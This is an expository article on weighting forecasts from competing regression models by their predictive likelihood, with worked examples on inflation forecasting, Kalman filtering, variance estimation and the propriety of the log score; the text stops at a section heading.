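# Predictive likelihood as a weight for combining forecasts from competing regression models

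## Competing regression models and the idea of weighting their forecasts

The predictive likelihood of a forecasting model is the probability density the model assigned to an outcome before it was observed. A forecaster unsure which of several models to trust can use their predictive likelihoods to weight their forecasts. Models that assigned higher density to past outcomes get more weight, and the weights change as new observations arrive. The main alternatives in forecast combination are equal weights and weights computed from past forecast errors.

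### Which predictors belong in the regression?

Suppose a central bank wants to forecast next quarter's inflation using past inflation and many other series that might help. Koop and Korobilis (2009), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, studied this problem for the United States with fourteen candidate predictors: the unemployment rate; employment; housing starts; the growth of GDP, consumption and residential investment; the Treasury bill rate; the gap between long and short interest rates; money growth; share prices; commodity prices; two indices from surveys of purchasing managers; and a survey of households' inflation expectations. Each has some support from economic theory or earlier forecasting studies.

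A regression expresses the variable of interest as a weighted sum of predictors plus an error. For inflation it might read

$$y_t = a + b_1 x_{1,t-1} + \dots + b_m x_{m,t-1} + c_1 y_{t-1} + c_2 y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $y_t$ is inflation in quarter $t$, the $x$'s are last quarter's values of the $m$ predictors, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the coefficients. If the coefficient on unemployment is −0.2, one extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the inflation forecast by 0.2 points, with everything else unchanged. The predictors carry the date $t-1$ because a forecast may use only what the forecaster had in hand. Statistical agencies revise many of these series for years afterwards, so Koop and Korobilis used, where they could, the figures available at the time of each forecast.

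Each candidate predictor can be included in the regression or left out, so $m$ predictors give $2^m$ possible regressions, or 8 for three predictors and 16,384 for fourteen. Below, a "model" means one choice of which predictors to include.

Picking the model with the best record and dropping the rest ignores how small its lead may be. If a regression on unemployment has narrowly outperformed one on survey expectations, choosing the first gives the second a weight of zero and discards any information the survey held about future inflation. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, add that economic series rarely come from a simple process with one fixed form, so the choice of a single "best" model is exposed to uncertainty about the data, the parameters and the form of the model. Changes in the economy add to the problem, since models adapt to a break at different speeds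 and the model that performed best over the last decade may be slow to recover from it.

Combining forecasts still has drawbacks. It requires finding the weights. Poor models make an average less accurate, as Wang and colleagues also point out, and models that use nearly the same information tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel.

### Point forecasts and density forecasts

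A point forecast is a single number, such as inflation of 2.0 percent. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so if the official figure is 2.5 percent, the error is 0.5 percentage points.

A density forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For example, a normal density forecast for inflation with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5 gives a probability of about 68 percent to inflation between 1.5 and 2.5, and only about 2 percent to inflation above 3. If the standard deviation were 1.0, the point forecast would be the same, but the probability of inflation above 3 would be about 16 percent, which would matter to a central bank worried about high inflation. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from other fields: hospital planners need to know how far case counts might stray from the central projection,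 and financial risk managers care more about the tails of the distribution than its centre.

Probabilities are areas under a density curve. The curve's height at a point is the probability the model assigns per percentage point of inflation near that point, so unlike a probability, it can exceed one. For example, a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.25 peaks at about 1.6.

### Priors and posteriors

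Much of the work on predictive likelihood is Bayesian, meaning that it uses probability distributions to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities. The prior distribution describes this uncertainty before the data are observed, and the posterior distribution describes it afterwards. For the unemployment coefficient, an economist might start from a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. After many years of quarterly data, the posterior might centre on −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Koop and Korobilis used a far vaguer prior for each coefficient, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 100, so the data almost entirely determine the posterior.

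Models can have priors as well. One option is to give all $K$ models the same probability, $1/K$. Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models*, instead gave each candidate variable a prior probability $\delta$ of belonging in the model. (A VAR, or vector autoregression, is a set of regressions that forecasts several variables together from their joint past.) With no cap on model size, setting $\delta$ to 0.5 makes every model equally likely. This still favors mid-sized models as a group, because most of the possible subsets of fourteen predictors are middling in size. The expected number of predictors is seven, and a $\delta$ of 0.2 lowers it to 2.8.

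Bayes' theorem turns prior model probabilities into posterior ones by multiplying each by the density that the model assigned to the data and rescaling the results to sum to one. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses these posterior probabilities as forecast weights. Within each model, the coefficients are also uncertain, so a Bayesian density forecast averages over their posterior distribution, which makes it wider than a forecast that accounts only for the regression error.

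### The combined forecast and its variance

Let model $k$ have the point forecast $\mu_k$, the mean of its density forecast $p_k(y)$, and let $w_k$ be its weight, with all weights non-negative and summing to one. The combined point forecast is the weighted average

$$\mu_C = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mu_k .$$

The same operation on whole densities gives the linear pool,

$$p_C(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(y) .$$

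The restrictions on the weights guarantee that the result is itself a density, never negative and with a total area of one. Wang and colleagues trace the construction back at least to Stone, who used it in 1961 to combine expert opinions. According to Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, Zarnowitz published averages of forecasters' histograms for inflation and output growth from an American survey in 1969.

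The variance of the pool has two parts. Writing $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of model $k$'s density, Wallis gives it as

$$\sigma_C^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(\mu_k-\mu_C)^2 .$$

The first sum is the average of the models' own variances. The second, usually called disagreement, measures how far their point forecasts are from one another.

Suppose model A, based on unemployment, forecasts inflation of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while model B, based on survey expectations, forecasts 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. With a weight of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, the combined point forecast is 2.4. The models' variances, 0.25 and 1.00, have a weighted average of 0.55. The difference between their point forecasts adds 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so the variance of the combined distribution is 0.79.

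A pool can therefore be wider than any forecast from a single selected model, and it should be, because the forecaster does not know which model is right. However, the disagreement term covers only the models in the set. If all of them omit the same oil shock, their forecasts may be close together and all wrong.

A linear pool of normal densities is not itself normal, and it can have two peaks when the means are far apart. Some forecasters avoid this by using a logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the densities and rescales the result. A logarithmic pool of normal densities is normal, but its variance omits the disagreement term. In the example, it has a mean of about 2.14 and a variance of about 0.36, less than half that of the linear pool.

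### Predictive likelihood

The weights, taken as given so far, can be derived from forecasting performance. Let $y^{t-1}$ denote all the data available through period $t-1$, including the predictors. Model $k$'s predictive density for the next outcome is then $p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1})$, a curve over the possible values of $y_t$. Once the outcome is known, the height of the curve at that value is the model's predictive likelihood for period $t$.

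If inflation in the example turns out to be 2.5, both models miss by half a point. Model A's density at 2.5 is about 0.48 and model B's is about 0.35. Model A has the higher predictive likelihood because it put more probability near the outcome.

Over a stretch of periods from $n+1$ to $T$, the predictive likelihood is the product

$$\prod_{t=n+1}^{T} p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) ,$$

and its logarithm, the log score, is the sum of the logarithms of the individual terms. Each factor uses only data from before its own period, so a model gets no credit for fitting an outcome it had already seen. In its simplest form the weighting rule multiplies each model's current weight by its latest predictive likelihood and rescales the weights to sum to one.

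### An older meaning of the same name

In statistics journals of the 1970s and 1980s, "predictive likelihood" instead means a likelihood function for a future observation, an idea that Lauritzen, Hinkley, Butler and others developed. This function ranks the possible values of that observation and has nothing to do with comparing models.

Hinkley (1976), in *On Predictive Inference*, wanted a likelihood function for future data, analogous to the ordinary likelihood function that ranks possible values of an unknown parameter. R. A. Fisher had proposed one earlier, but Hinkley showed that it failed the reasonable requirement that a likelihood for a future sample should approach the ordinary likelihood for the parameter as that sample grows without limit. Hinkley's own definition adds a candidate future value to the observed data and computes how probable the observed part would be given a summary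 of the combined record. Candidates that would make the observed data surprising get a low likelihood. Lauritzen had independently made much the same proposal in early 1974.

Suppose, for example, that inflation rose in 7 of the last 10 quarters, and treat the quarters as independent tosses of one biased coin. If inflation rises again in the eleventh quarter, the full record will have 8 rises in 11 quarters, and ten quarters drawn at random from it would contain exactly 7 rises with probability 8/11. If inflation does not rise, the record will have 7 rises in 11, and that probability is 4/11. The likelihood of a rise is therefore twice that of no rise.

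In the forecasting sense, predictive likelihood is calculated from a model. Under a Bayesian model that gives every bias of the coin equal prior density, the probability of a rise is 2/3. If inflation then rises, 2/3 is the model's predictive likelihood for that quarter, which can be compared with a rival model's. (For discrete outcomes, the predictive likelihood is a probability rather than a density.) The odds are the same as Hinkley's, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. But Hinkley's likelihood compares possible outcomes under one model, whereas forecasters use theirs to compare models on the outcome that occurred.

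Hinkley published the definition in *Predictive Likelihood* (1979). Many variants followed, which Bjornstad reviewed in *Predictive Likelihood* (1990). From here on, "predictive likelihood" has only its forecasting sense.

### Where the idea came from

People averaged forecasts and guesses long before anyone had a theory of how to weight them. The general analysis began when *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and used the past errors of each set to determine its weight. The method uses point forecasts and squared errors, so the weights don't depend on the rest of the forecast density.

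Another line of work started from the question of how to judge a probability forecast. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out an approach he called "prequential", combining "predictive" and "sequential". The statistician issues a probability forecast for the next observation, sees the outcome, forecasts again, and judges the forecasting system only by the record of forecasts and outcomes.

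In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), an interview by Vovk and Shafer, Dawid credited meteorologists, who had long scored probability forecasts against the weather, and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who urged statisticians to concentrate on things they can observe. Dawid saw little point in inferences about an unknown mean if nobody will ever learn whether they were right. He conceded that the attractive theory seems to need forecasts one step ahead, and that for someone who forecasts a week ahead every day, the results start to depend on assumptions about the process behind the data.

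Forecast combination and Bayesian model averaging (BMA) can be joined by weighting models according to their forecasting record. Eklund and Karlsson (2005), in *Forecast combination and model averaging using predictive measures*, proposed doing this by replacing the marginal likelihood in BMA with the predictive likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the density a model assigns to the entire data set, and they replaced it partly to guard against models that fit the past too closely. Andersson and Karlsson then extended the idea to models that forecast several variables together, where a good fit to variables the forecaster does not care about also raises the marginal likelihood.

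Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) developed a further version in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* to predict the thickness of metal strip as it left a rolling mill. New measurements arrived many times a second and several models were plausible, so they wanted weights that a computer could update quickly and that would let the favoured model change. Koop and Korobilis applied the method to quarterly inflation.

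## How a regression model produces a one-step-ahead predictive density

A regression's predictive density has to allow for two sources of uncertainty, the random error term and the estimated coefficients.

In compact form, the regression reads $y_t = x_t'\theta + \varepsilon_t$. Here $x_t$ lists the predictor values behind the forecast for period $t$, including a 1 for the intercept and any past values of $y$, $\theta$ lists the matching coefficients, and $x_t'\theta$ is the weighted sum. The error $\varepsilon_t$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $V$. For any given $\theta$ and $V$, the density of the next outcome is a normal curve centred on $x_t'\theta$. The predictive density averages these curves over the posterior distribution of the parameters:

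$$p(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = \int p(y_t \mid \theta, V)\; p(\theta, V \mid y^{t-1})\; d\theta\, dV .$$

For some models this average has an exact formula. For others the forecaster has to simulate it.

### Constant coefficients and a known error variance

Suppose that the coefficients never change and that the forecaster knows $V$. With a normal prior, the posterior for the coefficients after period $t-1$ is also normal, with mean $\hat\theta_{t-1}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_{t-1}$, which holds the variance of each coefficient and the covariance of each pair. The outcome is then the sum of two independent normal quantities, $x_t'\theta$ and $\varepsilon_t$, so its predictive density is

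$$N\!\left(x_t'\hat\theta_{t-1},\; V + x_t'\Sigma_{t-1}x_t\right).$$

*Bayesian Linear Models* (Christen, 2024) derives this result step by step and shows that $\hat\theta$ is a weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate. The least-squares estimate gains weight as data accumulate.

Take a regression with one predictor and no intercept. The posterior for its coefficient is N(0.5, 0.04), this quarter's predictor value is 2, and the error variance is 0.25. The point forecast is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Coefficient uncertainty contributes 2² × 0.04 = 0.16 to the variance, so the predictive density is N(1.0, 0.41). If the outcome is 1.5, the predictive likelihood is

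$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\times 0.41}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1.5-1.0)^2}{2\times 0.41}\right) = 0.459 .$$

The forecast was 0.5 too low, which suggests that the coefficient is higher than 0.5, though part of the miss is probably noise. Bayes' theorem raises the estimate of the coefficient by 0.04 × 2 / 0.41 = 0.195 for each point of forecast error, from 0.5 to 0.598. The coefficient's variance falls from 0.04 to 0.0244.

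The forecaster has to compute the density before making this update. With the updated coefficient, the same outcome would get a density of 0.592.

A vague prior has a large effect on the first few densities. With the prior variance of 100 that Koop and Korobilis used, the first forecast in this example would have a variance of 400.25, and its density could not exceed 0.02. A few observations are enough to bring the variance down.

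### What a plug-in density leaves out

A common shortcut is to treat the estimated coefficient as if it were the true one. This gives a "plug-in" density, here N(1.0, 0.25), whose value at 1.5 is 0.484. The full calculation gives 0.459, so the shortcut would have raised the model's predictive likelihood for this outcome. It does so whenever the forecast misses by less than about 0.56. For larger misses it lowers the likelihood, by a proportion that grows quickly with the size of the miss. At an outcome of 2.5, the plug-in density is 0.009 and the full density is 0.040.

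On average, the plug-in density performs worse than the full predictive density. Statisticians measure this with Kullback–Leibler loss, the expected shortfall in log density compared with a forecaster who knows the true distribution. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) recounts Aitchison's proof that, for normal data, the full predictive density under a flat prior has a lower Kullback–Leibler loss than the plug-in density. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023) calls plugging in a "malpractice" and reports that later work extended Aitchison's result to regressions with a known variance.

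The gap depends on $r = x'\Sigma x / V$, the ratio of coefficient uncertainty to error variance. Under a flat prior, the expected loss in log score is $r/2$ for the plug-in density and $\tfrac12\ln(1+r)$ for the full predictive density. In the example, $r$ is 0.64, so the losses are 0.320 and 0.247, and using the plug-in density lowers the expected log score by 0.073 per forecast. If $r$ were 0.05, the difference would be only 0.0006.

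With $d$ coefficients and $N$ observations, $r$ averages roughly $d/N$. This fits the large-sample result in *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015) that the full density's loss is about $d/(2N)$ and its advantage over the plug-in density appears only in terms of order $1/N^2$. The plug-in density is therefore harmless for a small regression on a long, stable record. It is misleading when the sample is short, the model has many coefficients, or this period's predictors are far from their usual values. It also favours larger models in a comparison, because it ignores coefficient uncertainty, which is greatest in those models.

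The full density's advantage depends on how one measures loss. Kullback–Leibler loss averages over the outcomes that actually occur, as the log score does. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) also examines the reverse version, which averages over the forecaster's own density and makes the Bayesian solution a plug-in density. The choice of prior also matters, as Komaki showed that a suitable non-flat prior always does better than the flat one when a forecaster predicts three or more independent normal variables together.

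### Unknown error variance

In practice $V$ is unknown, so the forecaster can give it a prior too. The calculation stays exact if $1/V$ has a gamma prior and the coefficients, given $V$, have a normal prior with covariance proportional to $V$. This joint prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior has the same form with updated parameters.

Let the prior guess for the variance be $S_0$, held with a strength equivalent to $\nu_0$ observations, and let $V A_0^{-1}$ be the prior covariance of the coefficients. In this notation, Christen's formulas after $n$ observations become

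$$\nu_n = \nu_0 + n, \qquad S_n = \frac{\nu_0 S_0 + \text{SSR} + D}{\nu_n} .$$

SSR is the sum of squared residuals, and $D$ measures the gap between the prior and posterior means of the coefficients, weighted by the prior precision. A prior that conflicts with the data therefore raises the variance estimate.

Averaging over both the coefficients and the variance turns the normal density into a Student t density:

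- its centre is $x'\hat\theta_n$, as before;
- it has $\nu_n$ degrees of freedom;
- its squared scale is $S_n(1 + x'A_n^{-1}x)$, where $A_n = A_0 + X'X$ and $X$ is the table of past predictor values.

The variance of the Student t density is the squared scale times $\nu_n/(\nu_n-2)$, if $\nu_n$ exceeds 2. The density looks like a normal density but has thicker tails, because $V$ could be higher than the forecaster thought. Each observation adds one degree of freedom, which makes the tails thinner. Christen's regression example starts with $\nu_0 = 2$ and has 42 degrees of freedom after 40 observations, so its density is close to normal except far from the centre.

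The table below gives three densities for the running example. The Student t density has ten degrees of freedom and the same centre and squared scale as the full normal density.

| Density | Outcome 1.0 | Outcome 1.5 | Outcome 2.5 | Outcome 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in normal, N(1.0, 0.25) | 0.798 | 0.484 | 0.009 | 0.000003 |
| Full normal, N(1.0, 0.41) | 0.623 | 0.459 | 0.040 | 0.0003 |
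| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.608 | 0.439 | 0.055 | 0.0037 |

The densities barely differ for ordinary outcomes. For an outcome of 3.5, however, the Student t density is about twelve times the full normal density and more than a thousand times the plug-in density, so a single quarter with that outcome can determine the weights for years.

### Coefficients that drift

Relationships between variables change over time, both in an economy and in a rolling mill, so Raftery and colleagues let the regression coefficients follow a random walk, $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is a normal shock with mean zero and covariance matrix $W_t$. The Kalman filter, a recursive algorithm, then estimates the coefficients in two steps each period.

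The prediction step comes before the outcome. The best guess for the coefficients stays at $\hat\theta_{t-1}$, but their covariance grows to $R_t = \Sigma_{t-1} + W_t$ because they may have moved. Choosing $W_t$ directly is hard. Koop and Korobilis's largest regression has 17 coefficients (fourteen predictors, two past values of inflation and an intercept), so its $W_t$ would have 153 distinct entries. Raftery and colleagues instead divide the old covariance by a forgetting factor $\lambda$, a number slightly below one:

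$$R_t = \frac{\Sigma_{t-1}}{\lambda} .$$

The predictive density is then $N(x_t'\hat\theta_{t-1},\; V + x_t'R_tx_t)$.

The update step comes after the outcome. Let $e_t = y_t - x_t'\hat\theta_{t-1}$ be the forecast error and $Q_t = V + x_t'R_tx_t$ the variance of the predictive density. The filter sets

$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{R_t x_t}{Q_t}\,e_t, \qquad \Sigma_t = R_t - \frac{R_t x_t x_t' R_t}{Q_t} .$$

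The earlier example was one pass through these formulas with $R_t = 0.04$. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, the next pass starts by raising the coefficient's variance from 0.0244 to 0.0257. If $\lambda$ is 1, the variance stays at 0.0244 and the model has constant coefficients.

Under this scheme, an observation $i$ periods old has weight $\lambda^i$ in the estimates, and the effective window, roughly the number of observations in use, is $1/(1-\lambda)$. A $\lambda$ of 0.99 gives a window of 100 observations. In the rolling mill, which recorded a sample every 4 centimetres, that is 4 metres of metal strip, while in quarterly data it is 25 years. Koop and Korobilis point out that five-year-old quarterly data keep about 80 percent of the latest observation's weight when $\lambda$ is 0.99, but only about 35 percent when it is 0.95. They regard the range between those two values as the reasonable one for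 inflation. (A separate factor, $\alpha$, discounts the models' past performance.)

A lower $\lambda$ also makes the predictive density wider. With constant coefficients, $\Sigma$ shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Dividing by $\lambda$ every period stops the shrinkage. For a model with $p$ coefficients, $x'Rx$ then settles, on average, at or somewhat above $p(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ times the error variance. With 17 coefficients, this adds at least 17 percent to the variance when $\lambda$ is 0.99 and at least 89 percent when it is 0.95. Large models with fast-moving coefficients therefore have wide densities, and can achieve high predictive likelihoods only if their point forecasts are much better.

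*Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (Catania and Nonejad, 2016) gives an example with 500 simulated observations. The variance of the final forecast was 0.429, of which 0.281 came from the regression error and 0.148 from coefficient uncertainty. A plug-in density, which ignores coefficient uncertainty, would have left out about a third of the variance. Coefficient uncertainty added more to the variance in that period because two of the predictors had unusually large values.

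The forgetting factor is convenient, but it assumes that the coefficients estimated least precisely drift most, because dividing $\Sigma_{t-1}$ by $\lambda$ amounts to setting $W_t = (1/\lambda - 1)\Sigma_{t-1}$. Economic theory gives no reason to expect this. A single fixed $\lambda$ also assumes that coefficients change at the same pace in calm periods and recessions. Following Dangl and Halling, Catania and Nonejad therefore run each regression with several values of $\lambda$, by default 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and treat each combination of predictors and $\lambda$ as a separate model with its own predictive likelihood.

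### Estimating the error variance as data arrive

The Kalman filter formulas still need a value for $V$. Raftery and colleagues treat it as constant and estimate it from past forecast errors. A squared forecast error is on average equal to $V + x_t'R_tx_t$, so subtracting the coefficient term leaves an estimate of $V$. They keep a running average:

$$A_t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\hat V_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\left(e_t^2 - x_t'R_tx_t\right).$$

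If $A_t$ is positive, it becomes the new estimate $\hat V_t$. Otherwise the old estimate stays. In the running example, the squared error is 0.25 and the coefficient term is 0.16, so the quarter contributes 0.09 to the average. If this is the twentieth observation and the old estimate was 0.25, the new one is 0.242. The rule is necessary because a forecast whose squared error is smaller than the coefficient term contributes a negative number, which could pull the whole average below zero early in the sample.

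A constant $V$ may suit a steel mill, but Koop and Korobilis thought the error variance of inflation had probably changed over time. They used an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent quarters more influence:

$$\hat V_{t+1} = \kappa \hat V_t + (1-\kappa)\left(y_t - x_t'\hat\theta_t\right)^2 .$$

They set the decay factor $\kappa$ to 0.98, for an effective window of 50 quarters. The volatility pattern was very similar to that from Stock and Watson's well-known inflation model, which requires simulation. The formula uses the residual left after the coefficients have adjusted to $y_t$, which is 0.30 in the example, rather than the forecast error of 0.50. The estimate of $V$ will therefore tend to be too low when the coefficients are very uncertain.

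Both methods account for uncertainty about the coefficients but treat the estimated variance as known. When the variance is estimated from about 50 observations, this matters mainly for extreme outcomes. Four standard deviations from the centre, a Student t density with 50 degrees of freedom is 2.5 times as high as a normal density.

A Student t version of the filter avoids the problem. Lavine, Lindon and West (2019) use one in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*. They let both the coefficients and the error variance drift, with a discount factor $\beta$ for the variance. Just before each forecast they multiply the degrees of freedom by $\beta$, and each outcome then adds one. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the forecasts settle at 19 degrees of freedom, so the tails stay thick no matter how long the sample is.

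*Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE* (2023) applies a related filter to shares on the Johannesburg exchange and gives the rule for updating its variance estimate. After each outcome, the filter multiplies the estimate by $(r_t + e_t^2/q_t)/(r_t+1)$, where $r_t$ is the degrees of freedom before the outcome, $e_t$ is the forecast error and $q_t$ is the squared scale of the forecast. An error of one scale unit leaves the estimate unchanged. With 19 degrees of freedom, an error of two scale units raises it by 15 percent.

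Noise is hard to separate from drift because a run of large errors may come from a rise in $V$ or from a change in the coefficients. Catania and Nonejad found in simulations that the two discount factors partly substitute for each other, and they advise keeping $\beta$ above 0.96 if it is set below one. In their example with 500 observations, they generated the data with an error variance of 0.1, but the final estimate was 0.28.

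### How a wrong variance distorts the weights

Mistakes like this affect the weights even if the point forecasts are excellent. Suppose three models always make the same point forecast, with errors that have a true standard deviation of 0.5. One model's density has the correct standard deviation, another's has 0.25, and another's has 1.0. On average, the narrow density's log score is 0.81 lower per period than the correct one's, and the wide density's is 0.32 lower. After ten periods at those rates, the correct model's predictive likelihood would be about 24 times the wide model's and about 3,200 times the narrow model's.

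Even a less accurate model can have a better average log score. If a fourth model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and its density reflects this, its mean squared error is 44 percent higher, but it scores better on average than both the narrow and the wide model.

Andersson and Karlsson count this sensitivity as an advantage. In their comparison of a precise model with a vague one, the precise model has the higher predictive density at the observed value when the forecast error is small, but the lower density when both models miss badly. The predictive likelihood thus penalises a model that fits the past closely and then forecasts poorly, whether because it has too many coefficients or because the economy has changed. Their argument is convincing for someone who will use the whole density, but someone who needs only a point forecast may discard a good one because of a poor variance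 estimate that could have been corrected separately.

### When no formula exists

Many useful models have no exact predictive density. Andersson and Karlsson's vector autoregressions are an example, because their prior treats the coefficients and the error variances as independent. The posterior is still accessible through Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that generate random draws of the parameters in proportion to their posterior probability. Given any one draw, the density of the next outcome is an ordinary normal density. The average over $R$ draws estimates the predictive likelihood:

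$$\hat p(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} p\!\left(y_t \mid \theta^{(i)}, V^{(i)}\right).$$

In the running example, three draws of the coefficient might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The corresponding forecasts are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and their densities at 1.5 are 0.158, 0.484 and 0.782. The average density is 0.475, fairly close to the exact 0.459. Real applications use many more draws; Andersson and Karlsson took 5,000. The forecaster must average the densities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the three logarithms instead would give the equivalent of a density of 0.391.

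An alternative is to simulate many future outcomes and fit a smooth curve to them, called a kernel density estimate. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) compared such methods and found that averaging the conditional densities gave the most stable scores at every sample size. The kernel estimate did poorly with few draws, and the log score amplifies its weakness in the tails. If few simulated outcomes fall near the one that occurs, the estimated density there depends mostly on chance.

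Simulation is also slow, since each model needs a new set of posterior draws every period. To save time, Andersson and Karlsson ran the sampler once and kept the same posterior over the whole evaluation period. When they updated the posterior every period in a few cases, the results were only slightly better, mainly for the longest evaluation period.

### Units and scale

The 0.459 in the example is a density per percentage point of inflation, so it depends on the units. If the forecaster records inflation as a proportion, with 1.5 percent as 0.015, the same forecast covers a range one hundredth as wide. The density must then be a hundred times as high, 45.9, to keep the area under the curve at one.

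Changing the units does not affect the weights as long as every model uses the same ones. The change multiplies every model's density by 100, so the ratio between any two stays the same. It adds about 4.6 to each model's log score every period. A log score therefore means little except in comparison with another model's.

Predictive densities are not directly comparable when the models' scales differ. Suppose one model forecasts quarterly inflation and another makes the same forecast as an annual rate, which is four times as large. The second model's density is a quarter as high, so after ten quarters the product of its densities would be smaller by a factor of about a million. Converting every density to a common scale corrects this. If a model forecasts $z = g(y)$ instead of $y$, its density for $y$ is its density for $z$ multiplied by the absolute slope of $g$. For the annual rate the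 slope is 4, which makes the two models' densities equal. For a model of $\ln y$ the slope is $1/y$, so the correction changes with the outcome.

No conversion can make predictive likelihoods comparable if the models forecast different variables. Koop and Korobilis forecast two measures of inflation, one from the GDP deflator and one from consumer spending, and the predictive likelihoods for one cannot be compared with those for the other. A joint density for inflation and unemployment also cannot be compared with a density for inflation alone, because its units are per percentage point of inflation per percentage point of unemployment. The comparison must use the first model's density for inflation alone. When the joint density is normal, the forecaster only has to keep the mean and variance for inflation and drop the rest.

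## Why the density at the realised outcome is used as the score

Economists often compare models by their squared forecast errors, which are easy to compute and don't require a density. The log score requires one, but it guards against overfitting, accounts for the precision implied by each model's density, and gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Its main weakness is that one surprising outcome can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

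### Extra predictors do not raise the score automatically

Adding a predictor to a regression never worsens the fit to the data used for estimation, because least squares can set the new coefficient to zero. It usually improves the fit, because the estimated coefficient fits chance patterns in those data. If the predictor is useless and the error variance is known, adding it raises the maximised log-likelihood by 0.5 on average.

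Adding a predictor does not automatically raise the log score, because each density uses only earlier data. A useless predictor adds an uncertain coefficient, which lowers the expected log score by about $1/(2N)$ per forecast after $N$ observations. Over quarters 41 to 160 these losses add up to about ½ ln(160/40) = 0.69, enough to halve the predictive likelihood. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recount a related result of Dawid's that over a long record of $n$ observations, the total log score behaves like the maximised log-likelihood minus ½ ln $n$ for each coefficient. That is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models of different sizes.

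This protection is incomplete, because a useless predictor can still raise the log score by chance, and among 16,384 regressions this will happen in some. The protection also fails if the forecaster chooses the predictors after looking at the whole record. If an economist designed a model in 2026 to explain the inflation of 2021, the design already relies on that outcome, even if the software computes every density from earlier data.

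### Errors count relative to the claimed precision

Squared forecast errors from past data give much the same protection against overfitting, but they ignore the variance each model claimed. For a normal density with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score is

$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac12\left[\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The last term divides the squared error by the forecast variance, so on its own it would favour models with very large variances. The $\ln\sigma^2$ term prevents that by penalising every model for the width of its density, whatever the outcome. If the errors have a true standard deviation of $s$, the bracket averages $\ln\sigma^2 + s^2/\sigma^2$, which is smallest when $\sigma = s$. This is why the model with the correct standard deviation scored best in the earlier comparison of three models with the same point forecasts.

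Some formulas that combine error and variance don't reward an accurate claim. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a published criterion that adds the squared error to the claimed variance, so a forecaster could always improve the result by claiming a variance of zero.

### Propriety

A score is proper if forecasters maximise its expected value by reporting the density they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Winkler and Murphy introduced the term in 1968, though the idea goes back to Brier and Good in the early 1950s.

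To see that the log score is strictly proper, suppose the forecaster believes the outcome has density $q$ but reports $p$. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the expected loss from reporting $p$ instead of $q$ is

$$\int q(y)\ln q(y)\,dy - \int q(y)\ln p(y)\,dy = \int q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy .$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$. It cannot be negative, because $\ln u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = p/q$ gives

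$$\int q\ln\frac{p}{q}\,dy \;\le\; \int q\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right)dy \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0 ,$$

and the left-hand side is minus the divergence. The divergence is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same density, so any misreport lowers the expected score.

The logarithm is essential because the density itself can reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. If the score were the density, a forecaster who believes in a standard normal density would expect to score 0.28 by reporting it honestly, but 0.38 by reporting that the outcome is certain to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, with uniform density. Gneiting and Raftery found the same problem in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. They looked for the best multiple of the spread between the runs to use as the standard deviation. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large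 as the spread, so the right multiple should have been above one, but the average density was highest at a multiple of 0.05.

Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, explain why propriety also matters for comparing regression models, which have no beliefs to misreport. If one of the models matches the process that generates the data, a proper score guarantees that this model has the highest average score in the long run. Under an improper score, an overconfident model could keep a higher average than the true one, however many forecasts are scored.

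Propriety guarantees little about how a score ranks models that are all wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. There are infinitely many proper scores, so propriety alone cannot justify choosing the logarithmic score.

### Locality

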